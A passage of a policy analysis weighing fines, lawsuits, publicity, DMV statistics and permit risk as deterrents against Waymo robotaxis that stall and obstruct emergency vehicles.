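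Preventing these incidents could easily cost a company more than the fines. If a technician costs $50 an hour, keeping one more on duty around the clock would cost about $438,000 a year, the equivalent of about 44 maximum penalties. Judging by the known incidents, very few cars would qualify for a penalty each year, and cities would not sue over all of them. A company that considered only the expected fines would not hire the extra technician.

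A lawsuit can cost much more than the fine. The city could demand internal records showing how long cars stood still, when staff found out and how many technicians were working. A judge could keep some records from the public, but the company would still have to show them to the city's lawyers. Waymo resisted releasing such figures after the December 2025 blackout, so it might prefer spending more on technicians to facing repeated lawsuits.

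Publicity has already made Waymo act faster than any fine has. It changed its software within six weeks of the blackout. But publicity depends on someone noticing the obstruction. In Austin, one that a bystander filmed drew far more attention than a possibly worse one a few minutes later.

The quarterly statistics that the DMV must publish for each manufacturer could put steadier pressure on the companies. If the statistics showed the slowest responses as well as the average, cities, riders, insurers and investors could compare companies without waiting for a video of an incident.

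The risk to a company's permit is the strongest deterrent, if companies expect the DMV to act. After the California freeway ban, Waymo paused freeway driving in every US market where it was available. The pause almost certainly cost Waymo more than the largest fine it could plausibly face under SB 1246. A city that wins several cases against one company could give the court findings to the DMV, making it harder for the department to treat each blocked fire engine as an isolated mistake.
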